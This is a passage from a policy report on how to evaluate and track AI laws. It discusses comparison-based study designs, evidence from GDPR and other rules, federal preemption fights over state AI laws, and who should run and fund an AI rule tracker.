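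States that pass AI laws also differ from those that don't. Preliminary results in UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* suggest that a state is more likely to act when its neighbors have, and that Democratic states focus on funding and economic development, while Republican and politically divided states focus on product safety. According to Babwah Brennen, the president's December 2025 executive order may also have encouraged state legislators to work on child safety, because it listed the subject among the areas that federal law should leave to the states.

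As with pandemic measures, a legislature may act because a problem is growing faster in its state than elsewhere, which breaks the assumption of parallel trends. And if neighboring states adopt laws together, the states most similar to the adopters have often adopted them too, so they can't serve as the comparison group.

### One model for every state

A company that sells the same chatbot nationwide can respond to State A's law by changing the chatbot only for users there or by changing it for everyone. In this invented example, the outcome is the number of harmful replies per 10,000 conversations with minors:

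| | Before the law | After, if the company changes only State A's version | After, if it changes the chatbot everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law) | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| State B (no law) | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Estimated effect of the law | – | −2 | 0 |

The law does more good in the last column, because it protects children in both states, yet the estimate is zero. A researcher who didn't know how the company had responded could easily conclude that the law had failed.

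Experts disagree about which response is more likely. Schwab and colleagues summarize both sides for EU rules. One view is that companies can use the same model everywhere, but give European customers full documentation and publish only the minimum elsewhere. This costs little because the expensive part, building the model, is already done. The other view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that maintaining a separate model for each market would cost so much that companies would use the European version everywhere.

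If each view is right about a different kind of duty, a disclosure rule should be easier to evaluate by comparing places than a rule about how developers train or test a model.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018, caused the same difficulty. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the law took effect. The researchers wanted to compare apps from EU developers with apps from six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Israel. But in the year after the law took effect, 42.1 percent of the EU apps disappeared, compared with 37.7 to 50 percent of those from the other six countries, so a simple comparison would have put the law's effect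 close to zero.

The GDPR may have affected developers everywhere, since it covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, or something else may have been removing apps worldwide. Comparing regions can't distinguish these explanations, so Janßen and colleagues looked for other evidence. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter until late 2017, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location, were about twice as likely to disappear within one quarter as apps that asked for none (29.7 against 15.6 percent). Google's removals of apps that broke its policies came well before or well after the spike. The GDPR is therefore the most likely cause, though the size of its effect is uncertain without a comparison group.

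### What comparisons found about the GDPR

Economists have studied the GDPR more than any AI law, so it is the best available preview. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviews their work. Most of the studies he covers found harm to companies:

| Outcome | Estimated change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Number of venture capital deals in EU technology firms | −26% | Mainly the United States |
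| Data that EU firms stored on Microsoft's cloud, second year | −26% | The United States |
| Computing that EU firms did on Microsoft's cloud, second year | −15% | The United States |
| Website visits and sales recorded by an analytics service | About −12% | The same sites a year earlier |

The comparisons with the United States can overstate or understate the GDPR's effect. If the GDPR led investors to move money from Europe to America, the method would count the shift twice. For example, if each region had 100 deals and ten moved, Europe would have 90 and America 110, so the estimated loss would be 20 deals instead of ten. If American companies also became more cautious because they had European customers, the estimate would be too small.

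The 12 percent figure for websites has a different flaw. After the GDPR, some visitors refused to let sites collect their data, so the analytics service recorded fewer visits even where traffic had not changed. The researchers could only calculate a range for how much of the drop was real.

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, used a design that removes some of these problems. They compared industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. A recession that hit all European startups equally would cancel out, because it would affect both kinds of industry. This is called a triple-difference design:

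estimated effect = (change in data-heavy industries − change in other industries) in Europe − the same difference in the United States

In the data-heavy industries, they found a relative decline of 19.2 percent in European funding rounds that had American investors but no European ones. The same design could suit AI laws that apply only to some sectors or users. For example, a study of a chatbot law for minors could compare minors' accounts with adults' accounts in states with and without the law. This comparison would work only if companies didn't extend the protections to adults.

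There is much less evidence of the GDPR's benefits, which Johnson attributes largely to the difficulty of measuring what consumers gained. Evaluations of AI laws could easily be lopsided in the same way, because investment figures are easier to get than figures on discrimination or harm to children.

### Companies that act early or late

EU lawmakers passed the GDPR in April 2016 but delayed enforcement until May 2018. The number of new apps began to fall before the law took effect, because developers consider future income when deciding whether to build an app. The existing apps that disappeared mostly did so when the law took effect, since their owners could keep earning money until then. A study that compared the number of new apps in the months just before and just after May 2018 would have missed part of the fall.

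Other companies were late to comply. In a survey that Johnson cites, most firms said they were not yet compliant when enforcement began. Websites used fewer outside technology vendors, such as advertising services, in May 2018, but the number returned to its earlier level within months. Regulators did not fine that industry until the end of 2020. A study of the first month would suggest that the rule worked, but extending it to the first year might suggest no effect.

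Early compliance will be especially hard to account for with frontier-model laws. New York's law starts on 1 January 2027, but developers have had to publish safety frameworks under California's similar law since January 2026. A developer covered by both may have little left to change when New York's law starts. A before-and-after comparison in New York would then show almost no effect, even if the two laws together had changed a great deal.

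A rule's start date can also move. New York City's law on hiring tools was due to start on 1 January 2023, but the city postponed enforcement to 15 April and then to 5 July, according to *Happy Early New Year*, a notice from the law firm Fisher Phillips. An employer that had bought an audit in December 2022 had already complied, while others could wait another six months. This difference in timing would make any change in July harder to detect.

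Colorado lawmakers replaced the state's 2024 AI law before it applied, so it would be wrong to count the state as having the law. Colorado may also be a poor choice for the comparison group, because its companies may have spent two years preparing for the law. The safest choice is to leave Colorado out of the main analysis and study the signing of the 2024 act as a separate event.

### Two events in one week

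The closest thing so far to an evaluation of an American AI law is a study of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law of May 2025 that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Because the law applies in every state, no state can serve as a comparison, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, compared sections within three websites. They counted weekly posts for 48 weeks in sections where people share or request deepfake pornography and in sections for other kinds of pornography.

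They used a synthetic control, which mixes several untreated units into one that tracks the treated unit before the event. Here is a small invented example:

| Weekly posts | Early weeks | Later weeks | After the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section B | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| Section C | 70 | 80 | 85 |
| Mix of two-thirds B and one-third C | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Deepfake section | 50 | 60 | 52 |

The mix matches the deepfake section exactly before the event, so its later value is a reasonable guess at what would have happened without the event. The estimated effect is 52 − 65, or 13 fewer posts a week.

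Activity actually rose after the House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025. One site's deepfake section had on average 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control, and 111 more new or returning contributors. On the second site, posts tagged as AI-generated rose by about 103 a week, while sections for older kinds of fakes and for celebrities showed no significant change. On 4chan, an anonymous forum, the section where users request such images had about 3,294 more posts a week.

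Several other events could explain these increases. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites of this kind, shut down a week after the vote, and its users may have moved to other sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore treat the vote and the shutdown as one event. The increase on the first site began in mid-March, around the date when British rules required websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April. AI image tools were also improving, which probably increased deepfake posts but not posts in ordinary sections, and a synthetic control made from ordinary sections can't account for that.

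The study shows that posting on these sites did not fall in the months after the vote. It is much weaker evidence that the law increased posting, although the paper attributes the increases to the combined event. It also can't show how many posts the shutdown prevented, because displaced users would have gone to these three sites.

The study also shows how having few comparison units can limit a result. To test for chance, the researchers treated each unaffected section as if it were the affected one and measured how far it departed from its own synthetic control. On 4chan they had ten usable sections, including the affected one. Even if the affected section departed most, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 10, which is above the usual threshold of 1 in 20. They marked the result as significant anyway because it was the lowest value possible. A study of a single state's law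 would have the same problem if fewer than 20 states, counting the adopter, were usable.

### Other studies of AI rules

Few other studies exist, and none seems to have estimated the effect of a state chatbot or frontier-model law. Researchers studying rules on hiring tools have mostly measured whether employers posted audits, as in *Null Compliance*, rather than whether discrimination fell.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 is the cleanest case so far. The ban was sudden and covered one country, and researchers could see how much code Italian programmers published on the platform GitHub. Even so, estimates vary widely:

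- Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used data on more than 8,000 users. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered.
- Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, had more than 36,000 users. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks.
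- *Beyond Code* (2025) compared 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal and estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4 percent.

The studies disagree partly because they looked at different periods and kinds of programmer. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, adds that the ban was short, that some programmers may have avoided it with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, and that not all had used ChatGPT beforehand. Including non-users lowers the average effect. If only a third of the developers in the last study had used ChatGPT, an average effect of 6.4 percent would mean about 19 percent for those who had. None of these studies measured whether the ban protected Italians' privacy, which was its purpose.

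Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, examined whether the announcement of the AI Act changed the number of approvals and patents for medical devices that use AI. They found no sustained, significant change over six years in most of their data. The EU's duties for high-risk systems have not yet started, so the study can only show how companies reacted to the prospect of them.

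### Rules that researchers could evaluate

The most useful model for a study of chatbot laws is *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the effect of laws requiring pornography websites to check visitors' ages. Louisiana and more than 20 other states have passed such laws since January 2023. Lang and colleagues built synthetic controls from states without these laws, using Google's data on searches in each state. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51 percent. Searches for a large site that didn't comply had risen by 48.1 percent, and searches for VPNs by 23.6 percent.

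The percentages don't cancel out, because each has a different starting point, and the researchers think total use probably fell. Searches are also only a proxy for visits, though the researchers checked that the two rose and fell together.

Lang and colleagues could do this because the laws applied to users in particular states, started on different dates and changed something outsiders could see. Google also had search data from before the laws, so nobody had to set up a measurement in advance.

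AI rules vary in how well they meet these requirements:

| Rule | Does the effect stay local? | Can outsiders see compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers publish safety frameworks | No, a published framework is available everywhere | Yes, but not whether developers follow it |
| Companion chatbots protect minors | Only if companies change the product state by state | Yes, by testing the chatbots |
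| Employers audit hiring tools | Mostly, because the duty concerns local jobs | Only if employers post the audits |
| Health insurers limit AI decisions on claims | Mostly, because the duty concerns plans sold in the state | If regulators publish how many claims insurers refuse |

Rules about deploying AI in a particular place are therefore better candidates than rules about building models. Rules that aren't laws can also be worth studying. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning AI-generated Content* (2026) reports that eighteen communities on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange banned AI-generated answers within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other communities there had no ban, and the posts are public, so researchers can compare the two groups. Such cases can show how people respond to an AI rule, but responses to a law may differ because a state attorney general has different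 powers from a volunteer moderator.

### What to arrange before a law starts

The most important step is to collect data before companies begin to respond, which usually means before a governor signs the law. Stoto and colleagues recommend taking many measurements before a policy starts, because a long baseline shows how much the outcome normally varies. If a study begins too late for that, researchers can still move the assumed start date earlier and check whether the result changes. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did this for the first site, the estimate rose only slightly, from 737 to 763 extra posts a week.

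Researchers can create their own data on chatbots. Nine companion chatbot laws start in 2027. Testers could hold the same scripted conversations about self-harm from states with and without a law, before and after the law starts, and record whether the chatbot offers a crisis hotline. Suppose the chatbot fails to offer one in 50 percent of conversations at first, and the law lowers that to 40 percent. With 1,000 conversations per state in each period, the random error would be about 3 percentage points, so a 10-point improvement would be easy to detect, which was not possible with the 36 incidents in the five states.

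The testers would need to cover many products, because even a thousand conversations with one chatbot reflect only one company's decisions. The tests would also reveal spillover directly. If a chatbot improved on the same day in Ohio and in a state with a new law, the company probably changed it everywhere, and the researchers would know that finding no difference between the states doesn't mean the law failed.

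Lawmakers can make a rule's effect easier to estimate by phasing it in for different groups in random order, as governments could have done when they reopened schools. For example, a city could randomly divide employers into three groups and begin requiring bias audits from one group every six months. Even after a law applied to everyone, a regulator could choose at random which companies to inspect first. Researchers could then estimate the effect of enforcement, which GDPR studies suggest can matter as much as the text of the rule.

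Company records would make such studies more precise. A state could require chatbot providers to give researchers monthly counts of flagged conversations by state and age group, starting a year before the main duties. Records for each provider would show a large improvement at one and no change at the others, which state totals can hide. Providers would also have to use the same definition of a flagged conversation throughout.

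Finally, researchers can publish their plan before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever model gives the answer they prefer. Lang's team registered its design in advance, then repeated the analysis under many reasonable alternatives. Before the first of the 2027 chatbot laws starts, researchers could name the outcome, the states, the dates and the smallest effect worth detecting, and state what they would conclude if companies changed their chatbots everywhere at once.

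## How governments could use an AI rule tracker

Someone drafting a chatbot bill may only want to read what other states have passed. A regulator may want to know whether a new rule would conflict with an existing one, which requires more careful coding of the rules. Learning which rules work is the most demanding use because it also requires data on outcomes, but most lawmakers who open a tracker will not be looking for this.

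### Copying, comparing and evaluating

A tracker needs little more than the text, status and dates of each law to show what other governments have done. Illinois legislators built their frontier-model bill on the laws of California and New York, as ABC News reported in June 2026, and then added a yearly independent audit. A tracker that keeps old versions would also show drafters the audit requirement that New York dropped.

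Seeing what others do can also lead governments to copy policies they don't need. Falisse and McAteer (2021), who studied seven pandemic trackers in *Visualising policy responses during health emergencies*, point to countries with few or no COVID-19 cases that imposed severe lockdowns, apparently because countries with a reputation for doing well had done so. Similarly, a legislature can't learn from a list of chatbot laws whether its own state has the problem that the laws address.

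To find overlaps and conflicts between laws, a tracker needs a separate record for each duty. Two laws overlap if one action can satisfy both, and they conflict if obeying one means breaking the other. From January 2027, a frontier developer that reports every critical safety incident within 72 hours will meet the deadlines in New York, Illinois and California, so those duties overlap. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that favors free markets, compares the three state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with a draft federal bill from June 2026, which also had rules on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers.

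The best example of learning which rules work comes from the pandemic, when Brauner's team found that a stay-at-home order added fairly little to the effect of other measures. Governments used such estimates, including the Belgian state in court. Nobody has studied an AI law as closely as these pandemic measures.

### The executive order and the federal review

Comparing AI laws became political in the United States on 11 December 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he argued that fifty different sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He also argued that some state laws, such as Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct outside the state's borders.

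The order did not itself displace any state law. It gave federal agencies these tasks:

| Task | Agency | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Justice Department | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
| Publish a review that names "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Not published by 22 June |
| Bar states with such laws from some federal broadband money | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Not issued by 22 June |
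| Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 | Proposed statement on 1 July |
| Consider a national reporting standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after the review | Still waiting for the review in June |

The results come from Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and a commentary by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026).

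The Commerce review would in effect be a policy tracker with one indicator, whether a law is "onerous", and funding would depend on how officials code each law. The order requires them to list laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. It does not otherwise define "onerous", so two officials could easily code the same law differently.

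Even the listed categories are hard to code. New York will require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and only a court can settle whether that kind of forced disclosure is constitutional. Officials would have to guess how a court would rule, and a wrong guess could cost the state broadband funding. The order also doesn't ask them to estimate what any law achieves. They may praise laws that promote innovation, but the review would list a law that prevented harm at some cost to companies only as a burden.

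### What the states did next

States kept passing AI laws, though fewer did so in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. ABC News describes a shift from broad attempts to make developers liable for bias to narrower bills. The Illinois frontier bill passed almost unanimously, and its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threat by saying, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Axios reported that the White House was also intervening in Republican-led states to change bills it disliked, a form of federal pressure that a list of laws would not record.

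Colorado backed down on its AI Act, though it is hard to establish exactly which pressure made it do so. Elon Musk's company x.AI sued on 9 April to block the act. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days after that, a court order blocked enforcement. Jung counts this as the task force's first victory. But legislators replaced the act before any court ruled on the lawsuits, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the case set no precedent on whether the federal government can strike down such a law.

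ABC News reported in mid-June that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state AI law, probably because the Justice Department had joined a company's lawsuit rather than filing its own. A tracker would need separate entries for the lawsuit, the federal intervention, the pause and the replacement. Otherwise, its users could conclude either that the federal government had gone to court against a state AI law or that it had not.

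On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. Colorado had already replaced the act by then.

### Who decides which law is stricter

Congress has the clearest power to preempt state laws, but it has not agreed on how to do so. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state rules aimed specifically at model development, but not general laws or rules on the use of AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the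 draft could have preempted all three state frontier laws.

The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the same day. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would preserve state rules on protecting minors, on companies that deploy AI and on what state governments buy.

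On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, under which a federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. If Congress required developers to report incidents within five days, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one. Under ordinary preemption, the federal deadline would replace both.

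Under floor preemption, federal law sets a minimum and states can be stricter, so whether a state law is stricter than the federal one would become a legal question. That is manageable if the laws differ only in a deadline, but a state with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents might also define incidents more narrowly. A court would then have to decide which law protects people more, and whether to compare the laws duty by duty or as a whole. A tracker with separate codes for each duty could show the court where the laws differ, which an overall score would hide.

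As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws as a group, so all three state frontier laws still stand. Democrats will control the House from January, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional oversight of AI companies in the coming year.

### Laboratories or a patchwork

Defenders of state laws often borrow an argument from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1932 Supreme Court dissent that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. They can point to Illinois, where legislators studied two earlier laws and added to them, and to Colorado, which replaced its ambitious act with a narrower one without imposing either on the rest of the country. They also argue that Congress has produced nothing to replace the state laws.

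Supporters of preemption cite the number of state bills and the cost of following many different rules. In a letter published by Rep. Gabe Evans's office, House members urged the Commerce Department to weigh the danger that conflicting state rules pose to American leadership in AI. They warned that the country could lose ground to China and said that general laws already protect consumers from many AI risks. CCIA, a technology industry group, uses its review of state bills to make a similar case.

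An older estimate for privacy law illustrates the costs they have in mind. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, projected that fifty different state privacy laws would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. The projection assumed that every state had its own law, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of AI rules today. Studies of the EU's privacy law don't help much either, because they measure the cost of one law covering many countries.

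A tracker of individual duties could make the cost argument more precise. Analysts could list every duty one company faces and count how many separate duties remain if it follows the strictest version of each. For the reporting deadlines in the three frontier laws, one would remain. For hiring software, more would remain, because no single step satisfies New York City's bias audit requirement, Illinois's ban on discriminatory uses and Connecticut's upcoming notice requirement. The patchwork argument is therefore stronger for some subjects than for others, and a total of state bills doesn't show which.

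In calling states laboratories, Brandeis assumed that an experiment would stay within the state, but a developer may change its model everywhere to satisfy one state's law. States have also passed well over a hundred AI laws a year without collecting the outcome data that would show other states whether to copy them.

### How much evidence to require

Some researchers think lawmakers need not wait for such data. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*) that evidence should inform AI policy and policy should help produce evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before models are released, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, collect reports of harm after release, and protect outside researchers who examine AI systems.

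Earlier that year, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof can lead governments to neglect some risks altogether. Harms that are new or hard to measure produce little evidence, and AI companies control much of the information that would reveal them. The paper also notes that defenders of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation.

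Casper and colleagues argue that governments should first make rules that generate evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reporting. They compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States against the list and found substantial gaps in all seven. Their comparison is itself a small tracker, built to show what governments have not yet done.

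Both papers recommend disclosure, outside scrutiny and reporting of harms, though their titles suggest less agreement. California's working group on frontier models had recommended much the same in a 2025 report that Bommasani helped write, which used the tobacco industry as an example of what can happen when companies withhold evidence. California enacted its frontier AI law a few months after the report.

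People still disagree about what to do while the evidence accumulates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by experts from many countries under Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may produce unnecessary or ineffective rules, but waiting may leave society unprepared if a serious risk appears suddenly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) favors policies that work under different views of the future, such as better defenses against misuse. It opposes drastic restrictions based on the fear of uncontrollable AI, because these could concentrate power in a few hands.

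Governments can reasonably ask for less evidence before requiring incident reports than before banning a product. If few incidents are reported, companies have done some paperwork and the state has learned something. Banning a harmless product does more damage, and the ban may prevent anyone from finding out that the product was harmless. Because so few incidents have been recorded, lawmakers should not treat a study that finds no significant effect as proof that a law failed.

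Through preemption, the FRONTIER Act would restrict state rules on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the areas where both papers recommend more rules. A single federal definition of an incident could produce better data than anything the states collect separately. But if the law replaced state duties with weaker ones, researchers would lose data they have only just begun to get. Even a good national rule would apply in every state, leaving researchers no group of states without it for comparison.

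### What people see in a score or a map

Many more people will see a map or ranking based on a tracker than will read its individual records. To measure the visibility of the seven pandemic trackers they studied, Falisse and McAteer counted how many other websites linked to each one. Oxford's tracker had about ten times as many links as its nearest competitors. Falisse and McAteer suspect this was because its Stringency Index reduced a country's policies to one number that journalists could easily chart.

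This is only a hypothesis. The tracker also had a polished website and a famous university's name. One of the runners-up, a European monitor run with the World Health Organization, was mostly text, with hardly any graphics. Links show how visible a tracker was, not whether it changed anyone's mind. The study did not test what readers took from the maps.

Pandemic trackers showed that a map can mislead even when all its numbers are correct. Falisse and McAteer point out that the same stringency score meant something different in Singapore, where the state enforced its rules strictly, than in the Central African Republic, where the government controlled little territory beyond the capital. The map from HIT-COVID, the Johns Hopkins tracker, labeled policies "strongly implemented" when its data mainly showed whether governments had adopted them. Oxford's dashboard left out the details and source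 of each policy, which were available in its raw data.

Maps also make some countries look behind. Falisse and McAteer cite research finding that repeated comparison makes governments worry about their reputations. That pressure can be useful if the score measures something good. During the pandemic it was hard to know whether a darker color meant a better policy, and the same is true of AI rules. If a map shaded states by their number of AI laws, a state with five minor deepfake laws would be darker than one with a single frontier-model law. Politicians could use the map to praise the first state or to call it overregulated.

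A better map would cover one duty at a time, such as reporting critical safety incidents. It could use separate colors for duties in force, duties passed but not yet in force, places where a search found no duty, and places nobody had searched. Clicking on a state would open the text of the law and its dates. Such a map would probably attract fewer journalists than an overall ranking. Falisse and McAteer conclude that trackers are more useful in an emergency when they keep the policy details and give context. They found that only one of the seven trackers, the United Nations' tracker of gender-related policies, named its intended audience. An AI rule tracker should decide early whether it serves legislative staff, researchers or the public, because each needs a different default view.

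### Who should run and pay for it

A first version of the tracker would not be very expensive. Schwab's team spent nearly two weeks of one person's work on each jurisdiction, if its members worked full time. At that rate, one person would need about six years to cover 150 jurisdictions. If a second person coded each jurisdiction independently, the work would take a team of about 12 people one year, and Oxford's pandemic tracker needed far more people than that. Keeping the records current is harder to finance, because funders prefer to pay for new projects.

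Universities have the clearest claim to independence, but their projects often depend on grants and students. Many pandemic trackers closed when these ran out, and Falisse and McAteer report that their own attempt at a tracker also stopped getting regular updates. Sharing the work, as CSET and its partner universities do with AGORA, can help because the other teams could continue if one lost its funding. Falisse and McAteer also found that core teams, often based in rich countries, had usually designed the categories, and that volunteers had little say over them. An AI rule tracker could give coders from other regions seats on the group that controls the codebook.

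Governments have steadier funding and direct access to their own laws, but they have a stake in the result. For example, the Commerce Department was supposed to judge state laws on behalf of a president who had already called for removing them. Governments may be more reliable at supplying the texts and dates of laws than at judging how strict those laws are.

The OECD already gets information from national officials, and its permanent staff give it an advantage over a university project, but its data can still go out of date. Falisse and McAteer noted in 2021 that the OECD's pandemic tracker had apparently received no substantial update since the middle of 2020. The OECD's members are also mostly wealthy countries, and it may be reluctant to publish a code that embarrasses one of them.

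Companies, trade groups and law firms often update their lists quickly because clients pay them to, but the lists reflect what those clients or members want. Industry money could still be useful if several companies paid into a common fund and had no say over the codes.

The tracker would probably work best if a group of universities in several countries did the coding, while the OECD and national officials supplied documents and corrected factual errors. Several governments and foundations could share the cost, so that no single funder could end the project or change a code by threatening to withdraw its money. The group should publish its codebook, sources, past versions and disagreements between coders, so that someone else could take over if it closed.

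Funding should last at least until researchers can study the effects of the rules that governments have already scheduled. A three-year grant that began in January 2027 would end only 17 months after the EU's last duties for high-risk AI systems start, before researchers could tell an early reaction from a lasting effect.
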